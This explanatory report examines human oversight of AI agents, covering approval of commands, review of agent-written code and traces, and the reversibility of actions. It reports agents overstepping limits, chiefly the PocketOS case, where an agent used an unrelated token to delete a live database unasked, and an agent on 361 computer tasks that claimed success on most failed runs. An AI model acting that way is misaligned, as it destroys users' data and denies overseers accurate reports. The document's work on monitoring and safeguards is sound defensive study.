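| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
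| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that the testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. As with two copies of one AI model, the second reviewer did worst where the first one failed. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate, d, from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would have had to review every request.

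The comparison leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier or the testers stopped in the experiment. At Gusto, one of the companies that use auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one refusal by the classifier, but that figure does not separate justified refusals from mistaken ones.

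### Did the testers get tired?

According to Anthropic, testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, but their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The drop among testers is consistent with approval fatigue.

But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, not the same people when fresh and when tired. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group or whether it chose the command's position at random. People who approve everything quickly may get through more requests in a session and so make up more of the late group. This could explain part of the fall, but the published figures do not show how much.

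Even if fatigue explains all of it, the effect on losses is limited, because testers stopped few dangerous commands even early in a session. The share that got through rose from 83% to 95%, an increase of about one-seventh.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and built the classifier, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most of its subscribers. In the same announcement, it promotes auto mode as a way to let agents run for hours and reports that business customers who use it produce about 25% more code changes. An outside vendor recruited the testers and recorded their answers, which gives some protection against bias. But the choice of commands matters as much, and Anthropic doesn't explain it in the announcement. The classifier is meant to catch destructive commands and commands that send data elsewhere. If the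 experiment used mainly obvious examples of these, the classifier may catch fewer than 89% of subtler mistakes.

The testers also had little to lose, because the code was not theirs and they would not have had to redo the work if a file was deleted. The same was true of the online workers in the survey by Ziadeh and Knoche. A developer working on her company's customer database would presumably check more carefully. But other features of the experiment should have made the testers more careful than usual. They knew that someone was evaluating them, although not on what, and anyone who read the command could see that it was dangerous.

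The 13.6% figure, like the 25% from the engine fire, is therefore not a universal catch rate. Still, about six in seven of these testers failed to stop an obvious disaster, even though the whole command was on the screen. Contrary to a common assumption, requiring a person to click "approve" does not guarantee that even obvious disasters will be stopped.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That may be sensible, but the experiment provides no evidence that people would review them well.

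### Approval in everyday use

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve requests without checking them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click by reflex. But interpreting that rate requires knowing how many of the requests should have been approved, and in everyday use nobody knows this.

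The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, about 13 times the rate at which they reject commands. This shows that people don't approve everything an agent proposes. But a user can reject a safe plan because she wants a different design, or because reading it made her realise what she forgot to ask for. These reasons are less likely to apply to a command that lists the files in a folder. Testing whether users also notice more errors in plans would require plans with known errors.

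Many users avoid approval requests. As of June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and Anthropic considers many of these rules broad enough to permit almost anything. About 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the instructions that control the computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. If an employer requires approval for every command, its staff may therefore have turned off some or all of the requests.

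Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to such use of their data. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means damage on the level of deleting records from a company's live database.

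This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but users chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may prefer manual approval because the work is dangerous, and would then have more accidents whatever kind of review they used. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm per session or per command.

### Code that passes its tests

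Many errors are harder to spot than a dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people handle such errors. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent that edited the code directly. Before handing in each task, participants had to run automatic checks, which they were told in the instructions covered only basic functions.

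In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it was wrong and failed the checks, with a comment that explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, an error that the checks did not detect. The tasks came in two rounds, each with one task of each kind, and after the first round the participants saw how their solutions had actually performed.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51%). In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Testing the code with a cancelled charge would not reveal the error. Testing it with an approved charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should have been zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 71 attempts.

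| What the participant did | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked for a problem related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by another route |

Hardly anyone accepted the code without checking it. The largest drop came between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In another five attempts, participants had the evidence but misread it, as some students did in the space-capsule experiment. Participants were as likely to do extra checks in the second round as in the first, so the improvement came from what they checked and how they interpreted the results.

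Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had missed a silent defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed one (79%), and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the thoroughness rating averaged 0.93 points higher for the task where they fixed it. However, they may have been remembering the extra work of repairing the defect. Repairs may also explain why people spent longer when they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes on average) than when they missed it (5.8 minutes).

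More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Previous use of AI agents showed no such relation. An accounts department therefore should not assume that a clerk experienced with agents will be good at catching their mistakes, unless she also knows accounting.

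### How long a warning lasts

Dissanayake and colleagues could use the order of the tasks to see whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. When the silent defect came directly after the failed checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). This suggests that one correct task was enough to make people less careful.

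The evidence is thin because only six people provided those 11 tasks, so two or three more fixes would have changed the result. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, and participants fixed only 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. The difference remained after a statistical correction for task difficulty, but the researchers call the result suggestive. Across all positions, people did no better after the visible failure (40%) than before it (39%).

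It also conflicts with the second space-capsule experiment, where students who had seen the aid fail once still caught 20 of 22 errors after 20 correct diagnoses. The results may differ because the two groups learned different things from the failures they saw. The students learned that the aid could give a convincing wrong diagnosis, the same kind of error they later had to catch. The programmers saw automatic checks detect the agent's mistake, and could reasonably have concluded that the checks would do so again. If this explanation is right, the clerk will learn little about forged letters from seeing the bank reject a misspelt account name.

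### Checking work that an agent has finished

An agent's report of its own work is a poor guide to whether something went wrong, so the person supervising it needs another way to see what happened. *CURA* (2026) describes a test of an agent on 361 computer tasks, such as editing files and changing settings. Of the 71 runs that failed, 64 ended with the agent claiming success, and none ended with it declaring failure. The agent had an option to report that it could not do the task, but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

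Most AI agent products offer a trace, a record of the agent's steps with explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traces help people find errors. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and each of the three studies involved 12 employees of a large technology firm.

The first study had people use a web agent called Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the children's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

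In the second study, participants judged answers from finished runs using different summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to difficulty. But participants' explanations suggest that the type of summary also mattered, since several who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the payment office, an agent that opened the invoice, matched it to the order and retrieved the account number from the latest letter would also seem to have followed a reasonable process, even though it would send the money to the fraudster.

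In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared Magentic-UI's ordinary display with a new one that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference well within the range of chance. They found errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. However, the average confidence of people who accepted a wrong answer also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

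People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, a count worked out from the published averages. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants rejected with the old display. So d stayed at 54%, while the reviewers became more confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green ticks that the new display put beside each completed requirement. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met also got a tick.

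Participants in that study had about five minutes per answer and could search the web, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. The 54% catch rate may therefore overstate how often people catch errors in practice, except when the reviewer would personally suffer from the error.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which analyses users' accounts of failures, also concludes that visible traces do not ensure effective oversight. It recommends showing evidence from the system the agent acted on, such as screenshots or a short video. For a payment, users would see the bank's record of the transfer instead of the agent's statement that it had paid the supplier.

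### Planning the work together

People also try to prevent errors before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it as it ran and reviewing the result. Interviews like these do not measure how many errors each activity prevents.

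Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising an agent in a study of 48 people using live websites. The agent took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but once such an action became visible, these strategies did not improve people's success at correcting it to the same degree. Interviews and comments suggested that people intervened when they recognised that a moment called for their judgement, and that having the controls was not enough.

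In the formula for expected loss, planning together mainly lowers p, the failure rate, and has less effect on d, but it is still useful. Suppose that 0.5% of payments are wrong, the clerk catches half of these, and each error the clerk misses costs $1,000. The expected loss is $2.50 per payment. Halving the number of wrong payments reduces it to $1.25, as would raising the clerk's catch rate from 50% to 75%. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results don't suggest that any of the displays they tested would raise the catch rate by nearly that much.

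A person who reviews an AI agent's plan can catch only the errors that are visible in the plan. If the plan is "Pay all invoices due by Friday, largest first", a clerk can object to the order of payment or to a disputed bill. The plan contains no account numbers, so she could improve it in several ways and still miss a payment to a fraudulent account.

### Is an action harder to catch than advice?

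None of these studies of language models and agents presented people with the same error both as advice and as an action, so differences between the results in the table may not be due to whether the system advised or acted.

| Study | What the system did | How common errors were | Errors that people resisted, stopped or found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Suggested a rating | 12 of the last 40 | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
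| Doctors in Pakistan | Suggested a diagnosis | 3 of 6 | About 62%, by the estimate above |
| Anthropic | Asked to run a command | One per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Edited code that a person then handed in | Silent defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Finished the whole task | Half of the answers | 54% |

The catch rate does not fall as the system does more, as it should if the system's acting were enough to make people careless. The inexperienced radiologists received only advice and resisted wrong advice just 20% of the time, while people who reviewed an agent's finished work found more than half of the errors. The catch rate was lowest among testers whose agent asked to act, but they differed from the other groups in almost every way that might matter.

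The testers met one bad command in a session that could include more than 50 requests, whereas errors in the other studies were common enough for people to expect them. The testers were also protecting someone else's imaginary project. Commands appear in the middle of other work, where people are likely to answer quickly, while the programmers worked on one task at a time and spent several minutes on each. The studies also count catches differently. The testers only had to refuse the command, but the programmers had to find and repair the defect, so their 39% excludes a few defects they recognised but failed to fix.

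The first space-capsule experiment is still the closest to a fair comparison. It detected no difference between an aid that carried out repairs after a person confirmed them and one that only named a cause, but its groups were too small to rule out a difference.

A better experiment would show clerks the same forged letter under different arrangements. Some would get a recommendation and enter the payment themselves, some would approve a prepared transfer, and others would have until four o'clock to cancel the transfer before it went through. All groups would need the same deadline, other work and number of genuine invoices. If each clerk saw one forgery, distinguishing a 50% catch rate from a 40% one would take nearly 400 clerks per group. Anthropic's experiment was almost that large for a single arrangement of this kind, so a big company could afford it.

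Until someone runs it, the manufacturer has no good reason to lower its estimate of d just because the system acts rather than advises. But acting usually brings more requests, less time for each, or less of the evidence on the screen, and any of these is a good reason to lower the estimate.

When a system acts, it matters whether people notice an error before or after it takes effect. The participants who reviewed Magentic-UI's answers did so after the runs had ended. If the clerk spots the fraudster's account among Friday's completed transfers, her discovery does not count towards d, because the error has already taken effect. It saves the company money only if the bank can still get the payment back.

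## Finding out whether an action can be undone, and making it so

If the clerk finds the fraudster's account among Friday's completed transfers, the loss depends on whether anyone can still get the money back. Suppose the company can undo a share r of the errors that pass review, at negligible cost. The expected loss per payment is then p × (1 − d) × (1 − r) × L. In the earlier example of a more reliable system with larger payments (p = 0.5%, d = 15%, L = $10,000), the expected loss was $42.50 per payment. Undoing half of the errors that pass review would reduce it to $21.25. To save as much through review alone, the clerk would have to raise her catch rate from 15% to 57.5%, a bigger improvement than any display in the previous section produced.

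### Three conditions

An action may be irreversible even if the software has an "undo" button. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. First, a complete record of that state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, whoever will restore it must already have the authority and the means to do so. The paper requires this of the agent itself, but for a company it is enough if someone present can do it. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of everything the system did may meet only the first condition.

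| Action | Is the earlier state on record? | Can someone present restore it? | Has an outsider seen it or acted on it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a private file with a version history | Yes | Yes, anyone who may edit the file | No, unless someone has shared or used it | Reversible |
| Sending an email to a supplier | Yes, the sender knows what went out | No, the supplier controls its own mailbox | Probably, within minutes | Irreversible |
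| Sending a bank transfer | Yes, to the cent | No, once the money has reached another bank | Yes, the recipient has the money | Compensation at best |
| Deleting a database | Only if a backup exists elsewhere | Only if that person controls the backup | Yes, if customers were using it | Anywhere from reversible to irreversible |

An email program with an "undo send" button holds each message for a few seconds before sending it. The button can cancel the message during that delay but can't retrieve it afterward.

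Whether an action can be undone can also change during the day. If the payment system puts a wrong price into a private file at ten o'clock, the clerk can restore the old version. If a salesperson quotes that price at eleven and a customer orders, the clerk can still restore the file at noon, but the company may have to honour the order.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested policy. The examples from the payment office are not theirs.

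| Class | What recovery takes | In the payment office | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading an invoice | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state, which no outsider has seen | Editing a private draft | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and knowable cost | Placing an order that the company can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or act within an approved budget |
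| R3, hard to recover | A person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing the clerk's access to the bank | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Emailing confidential prices to a competitor | Never act alone |

An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. An unclassified tool counts as R4. The class can also depend on the details of a request, but Waghmare and Sufi warn against lowering it on superficial grounds. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT usually only reads data, but it can call functions that change something.

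Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels, with AI assistance, for 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. They judged that 333 of these tools change nothing. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. Toolmakers can attach hints to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but the hints cannot express compensation. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes, the results differed from their own labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare.

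The labels are doubtful. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and left two unrated. Sufi's ratings matched the draft labels in 75 of the remaining 148 cases and were higher, meaning the action was harder to undo, in 67. Of the 31 tools that the draft called restorable (R1), Sufi agreed about only one. Some disagreements were about definitions, such as whether an automatic notification counts as showing the change to an outsider, so the match rate does not measure accuracy. But the draft and the review agreed least about R1, the class in which an agent may change things without asking.

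The software that applies the classes passed all 738 checks of its rules. The expected answers came from those same rules, so passing shows only that the software follows them. The preprint offers no evidence that using the classes reduces harm.

### When undoing destroys something else

Its experiments are more useful than its labels. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the snapshot from before the agent's edit also erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A more cautious procedure restored the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and otherwise left the problem to a person. A third procedure compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit, but a person still had to step in when both edits were on the same line.

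In a similar test with a database, an agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the undo command deleted the table along with the row. The database was then identical to its state before the agent acted, so an automatic check comparing the two would have reported a successful recovery.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. The documented command for undoing a commit (a saved set of changes) worked in ordinary cases. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files but not the markers that show a merge is in progress. If a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's, because it goes back only one commit.

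Even closing a browser tab could not always be fully undone. When the researchers reopened the tab, Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered text from an editor with formatting.

These tests used a few artificial files, and no two people edited at the same moment. They can't show how often an undo fails in practice, but a single failure disproves a claim that it always works.

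The payment office could easily make the same mistake. If the manufacturer restores Monday's supplier records to remove a fraudster's bank details, it also loses the three suppliers the clerk added on Tuesday. The hosting company Railway describes a safer method in its guide *Point in time recovery*. The method restores the old database as a separate copy while the current one keeps running, so staff can copy across only the rows they need. This takes longer, and someone has to know which rows to copy.

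### Compensation

When nobody can restore the earlier state, a company may still be able to offset the action's effect. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a systematic way to do this in databases. The method splits a long job into a sequence of smaller transactions that can take effect between other people's transactions. If the sequence stops partway, the system runs compensating transactions for the steps it has completed.

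Suppose the manufacturer's system orders a machine by reserving the budget, paying a deposit and booking a carrier. If no carrier is available, the system asks the seller to return the deposit and then releases the budget.

Compensation changes the current value instead of restoring the old one. If a step took one of 40 free seats on a flight, the compensating step adds one seat to the current number. Setting the number back to 40 would erase from the count any bookings other passengers had made since, just as restoring the snapshot erased the colleague's paragraph.

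One drawback of compensation is that other people can see and react to each step before the job is finished, so another department might drop a purchase because the machine seems to have used up the budget. The compensating step can also fail, for instance if the seller keeps the deposit. Steps without a reliable compensation are therefore best placed after every other step that might fail. In this example, the system should book the carrier before paying the deposit, provided it can cancel the booking.

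A failed booking produces an error message, but a payment to a fraudster goes through normally, so compensation doesn't start until a person discovers the fraud. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) deals with transactions like this payment, which are correct by the system's rules but turn out to be mistakes for reasons outside the system.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, score restoration and compensation on one scale from 0 to 1. Before an agent uses a tool, their program looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse the action, using a handwritten table of tools and their inverses. A step that restores the earlier state gets a score w, the table author's confidence in the entry. A compensating step gets w × (1 − loss), where the loss is a weight for what the compensation leaves unrepaired, such as a cancellation fee. An irreversible step gets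 0. The weakest step determines the sequence's score, and the program blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

This score mixes uncertainty with cost. A score of 0.81 could mean that the author is 81% confident of full recovery, or 90% confident of a recovery that loses 10%. The manufacturer would want to know which, because it could accept a known fee more easily than a 19% chance of losing the whole payment.

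Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six AI models in three areas of simulated customer service. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations, with the largest gains among weaker models handling airline bookings. Scores often fell in retail, where the program blocked returns and exchanges, which customers can have good reasons to request. A version that blocked nearly every change to an airline booking gained about as much as the full version, so the benefit may have come from general caution rather than from the search for ways to undo actions. The program never carried out its undo sequences, so the test does not show whether they work.

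### Making actions easier to undo

The manufacturer can change how its system acts, often without new AI. The simplest change is to have the system prepare drafts or staged changes that take effect only when someone releases them. On Railway, for example, users can review a batch of changes and discard individual ones before any take effect. The drawback is that work waits for a person, who may release it without reading it. Drafts must also not affect anything else before they are released. If a cash forecast includes draft payments, a wrong draft makes the forecast wrong.

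Snapshots let the system act immediately, but its login must not be able to delete them. Otherwise one mistake can remove both the data and the snapshots. The manufacturer has to pay for storage, manage a second login and practise restoring the data.

A company also has to keep snapshots for longer than it takes to discover errors. An administrator writing for Red Hat, a software company, described an online shop whose staff estimated that they might need four hours to discover a devastating fault. If the shop had kept only the last three hourly backups, all three could have contained the fault by the time staff found it. But a company can't keep everything forever. In Google's *Data Integrity*, privacy includes destroying data within a reasonable time after a user deletes it.

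Delaying an action gives people time to cancel it, but also makes it late. The manufacturer can limit this problem by delaying only the riskiest payments, such as those to newly changed accounts. If one payment in 100 goes to such an account, this delays about five payments a month.

Caps limit damage rather than undo it. The manufacturer sends about 25 payments on a working day. If they average $1,000, a daily cap of $40,000 would rarely block routine payments, but someone would have to make an exception for a $90,000 tax payment and remember to restore the cap afterwards. Limits on speed also contain damage. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that an agent deleted more than 460 files a second. A limit of 100 deletions an hour would have stopped it after about a fifth of a second, with the other 47,900 files still intact. Such a limit doesn't help if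 a single command can delete everything.

In a gradual rollout, the manufacturer uses the new version to pay a few suppliers first and adds the rest later. The manufacturer has to run two versions for a while, and the rollout reveals only faults that show up quickly in a small group. By the rule of three, 50 payments without an error show only that the failure rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence.

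Finally, software can stop the system when something looks wrong. Suppose the bank rejects 1% of ordinary payments because of a harmless mismatch in the name. If the system stopped after every rejection, it would stop on about 22% of working days, or roughly once a week. If it stopped only after three rejections in one day, harmless mismatches would stop it about once in two years, but two payments with real errors could come before the stop. Stopping also has to leave the system in a known state. If it halts between paying an invoice and recording the payment, it may pay again when someone restarts it. Someone also has to decide in advance what stopping involves, which Knight Capital had not done.

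For some actions, the best choice is to remove the system's ability to take them. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* argues, about the company's own database software, that better warnings are not enough if the agent can still start the catastrophic action. A payment system doesn't need permission to delete supplier records, so the manufacturer loses nothing by withholding it.

### How long an undo window should be

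The right length for an undo window depends on how quickly people notice errors. Suppose they take six hours on average and that the times follow an exponential distribution. This means that the chance of someone noticing an error in the next hour is the same however long it has been there. The share that people notice within t hours is

1 − e^(−t/6)

For a 24-hour window this is 1 − e^(−4), or about 98%. A 12-hour window covers 86%, and a 48-hour window covers 99.97%.

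An average of six hours does not guarantee these figures. Suppose people notice 95% of errors after one hour on average and the other 5% after 101 hours. The overall average is still six hours, but a 24-hour window covers only 96% of errors, so about twice as many outlast it. The manufacturer should also count the window in working hours, because a 24-hour window that opens at five on a Friday afternoon closes while the office is empty.

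A more serious problem is that some errors become visible only after the action has taken effect. Suppose that when a payment goes to a fraudster, the real supplier complains an average of six hours later that its money hasn't arrived. If the manufacturer holds the payment for 24 hours, the complaint also comes 24 hours later. The window therefore covers none of these errors, and extending it to a week would not help.

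If 60% of errors are visible while a payment waits and the other 40% only after it goes out, a 24-hour window catches 98.2% of the first group, or about 59% of all errors. Doubling the window adds only about one percentage point. To catch more, the manufacturer must make the other errors visible sooner. It could notify the supplier through the old contact details as soon as the system records a new account, so that the real supplier can object before any money leaves.

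A company can make deleted data unavailable immediately but wait before erasing it. Railway does this with its "soft delete." According to an automated reply in its support forum, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, the storage stops working normally at once, but Railway preserves the data for 48 hours and emails administrators a link that restores it. Users notice a mistaken deletion because the service fails, and the company can still reverse it. If a host instead kept the database running for 48 hours and then erased it, the service would not fail until the data was gone.

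### The deletion at PocketOS

In April 2026 Railway, which hosted a database for PocketOS, had this kind of undo window, but it did not apply to the route that an AI agent used. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. Its founder described what happened in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and Railway later gave its own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

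On Friday 24 April, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment. It hit a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for a token, a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in the account.

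The agent then sent a single delete command through Railway's programming interface. Within nine seconds, the volume holding the live database that PocketOS's customers were using was gone. Railway would have kept the data for 48 hours if a person had deleted the volume through its website, but the deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only the test environment, although a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it.

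The recent backups disappeared from view with the volume, and the newest one PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, Chandler (2026) quotes Railway's explanation that much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought somebody else was handling the request.

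Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS got everything back, but some earlier accounts, including Techzine's, describe the loss as partly permanent.

| Change | Probable effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
| A written rule against destructive commands | None, because the agent already had one |
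| A limit on the number of commands per hour | None, because one command was enough |
| A token limited to managing web addresses | Stopped it, unless the agent found another token |
| The 48-hour window on the programming interface | Reversed it after a short outage |
| Recent backups under a separate login | Reduced the loss to data entered since the last backup |

The 48-hour window would have reversed the deletion more reliably than any other single change. Crane contacted Railway's management within ten minutes, so even a one-hour window might have been enough. The window would have worked regardless of why the agent deleted the volume or which token it used. Railway has since extended the window to its programming interface.

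The danger was already known. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days earlier, and a Railway employee explained in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the window applied only to deletions made through the website.

Abdelwahab points out that PocketOS could have had a token limited to one project or environment. But such a token might still have allowed the deletion if the web addresses belonged to the same project as the live database. Crane complained that Railway did not let customers limit a token to particular operations.

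The deletion fails the test for reversibility even though Railway recovered the data. A record of the earlier state existed, but PocketOS could not restore it without Railway. Outsiders had also acted on the change, since the rental companies had spent a Saturday improvising. By the time the data came back, PocketOS had been running on the old backup for at least a day, so replacing the current database with Friday's would have erased anything its customers had entered since.

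A company can't count on such a rescue. Chandler also describes how Alexey Grigorev's agent deleted the live database of his course platform while trying to remove duplicates it had created. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, after he paid for faster support. Grigorev then left the agent unchanged but added more backups in more places, protection against deletion and a daily test that restores the data.

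### Reversible actions can still do harm

Restoring the earlier state does not remove the harm done in the meantime. Suppose an agent switches off the manufacturer's online shop by mistake, and the shop normally earns $2,000 an hour. Anyone can switch it back on with one click, but if nobody notices for six hours, the company loses $12,000. A duplicate payment of $100 costs far less, even if the company never recovers it. In a hospital, an agent that wrongly silenced an alarm could do irreversible harm within minutes, even though any nurse could change the setting back.

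Conversely, many irreversible actions are harmless. Nobody can unsend an email thanking a supplier for a delivery, but if the manufacturer applied the suggested policy for R4 literally, its system would need permission to send every one. Waghmare and Sufi themselves say that reversibility does not replace an assessment of severity. The manufacturer therefore needs two estimates for each action: how much of the effect it can undo, and how much harm an error would do before and after that correction. Irreversible actions can go ahead under a cap if an error would do little harm, and the main candidates for human approval are those where it would do serious harm.

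### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a further argument for caution about irreversible actions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. A society that preserves the land can still develop it later, but it can't restore the wilderness after building on it. If people may learn more in the meantime, preservation has extra value, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD, in its treatment of cost-benefit analysis, describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

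Suppose a letter asks the manufacturer to pay a $10,000 invoice into a new account, and there is a 5% chance that the letter is a fraud. If it is genuine, paying on time is worth $1,500 to the company, after the price, because the supplier keeps delivering. If not, the company loses $10,000. The average value of paying today is

0.95 × $1,500 − 0.05 × $10,000 = $925

This is better than never paying. But the clerk could phone the supplier tomorrow and find out for certain whether the invoice is genuine. She would pay only if it is, and would then owe a $50 late fee. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × $1,450, or $1,377.50, which is $452.50 more than paying today.

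The gain comes entirely from what the clerk learns by phoning. If she waited a day without phoning and then paid, the average value would fall to $877.50. That loss is a reason to decide who will check held payments before introducing the hold. Waiting would also be pointless if the company could always get its money back, because it could pay today, phone tomorrow and reverse any mistake.

Waiting isn't always better. The OECD notes that benefits as well as costs can be irreversible. If the supplier will cancel the contract unless it receives the money today, the company can't get the contract back by paying tomorrow. Losing it would cost $1,500 in this example. If waiting made that loss certain, paying today would be better despite the 5% chance of fraud, though a same-day phone call would be better still.

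## Deciding which actions need human approval

The manufacturer makes 500 payments a month, too many for its clerk to phone every supplier before paying. She doesn't need to check many of them, because drafts, caps and undo windows keep the cost of an error low or let someone reverse it. For the rest, the manufacturer has to decide which payments wait for her approval, when she gets the request, and how the system identifies them.

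### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) analyses this kind of decision for LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings. LookOut read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

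Horvitz's rule is that a program should act only if acting has a higher expected utility than not acting. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If q is the probability that the user wants the action, the two expected utilities are

acting: q × u(act, wanted) + (1 − q) × u(act, unwanted)

not acting: q × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − q) × u(wait, unwanted)

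They are equal at a threshold q*, above which the program should act. Solving for it gives

q* = H / (H + B)

where H is the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it and B is the benefit of acting when the user does, each compared with not acting. Take the letter from the previous section, which asks for $10,000 to go to a new account. Paying is worth $1,500 if the letter is genuine and costs $10,000 if it is a fraud, so the system should pay rather than do nothing only if the letter has at least an 87% chance of being genuine.

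Asking is worthwhile when the answer is likely to change what happens. Suppose the clerk can phone the supplier for $20 and always learns the truth. Phoning is better than not paying if the chance that the letter is genuine exceeds 1.3% ($20/$1,500), and better than paying at once if the chance of fraud exceeds 0.2% ($20/$10,000). Glancing at the prepared payment instead would cost $2 and catch 15% of frauds.

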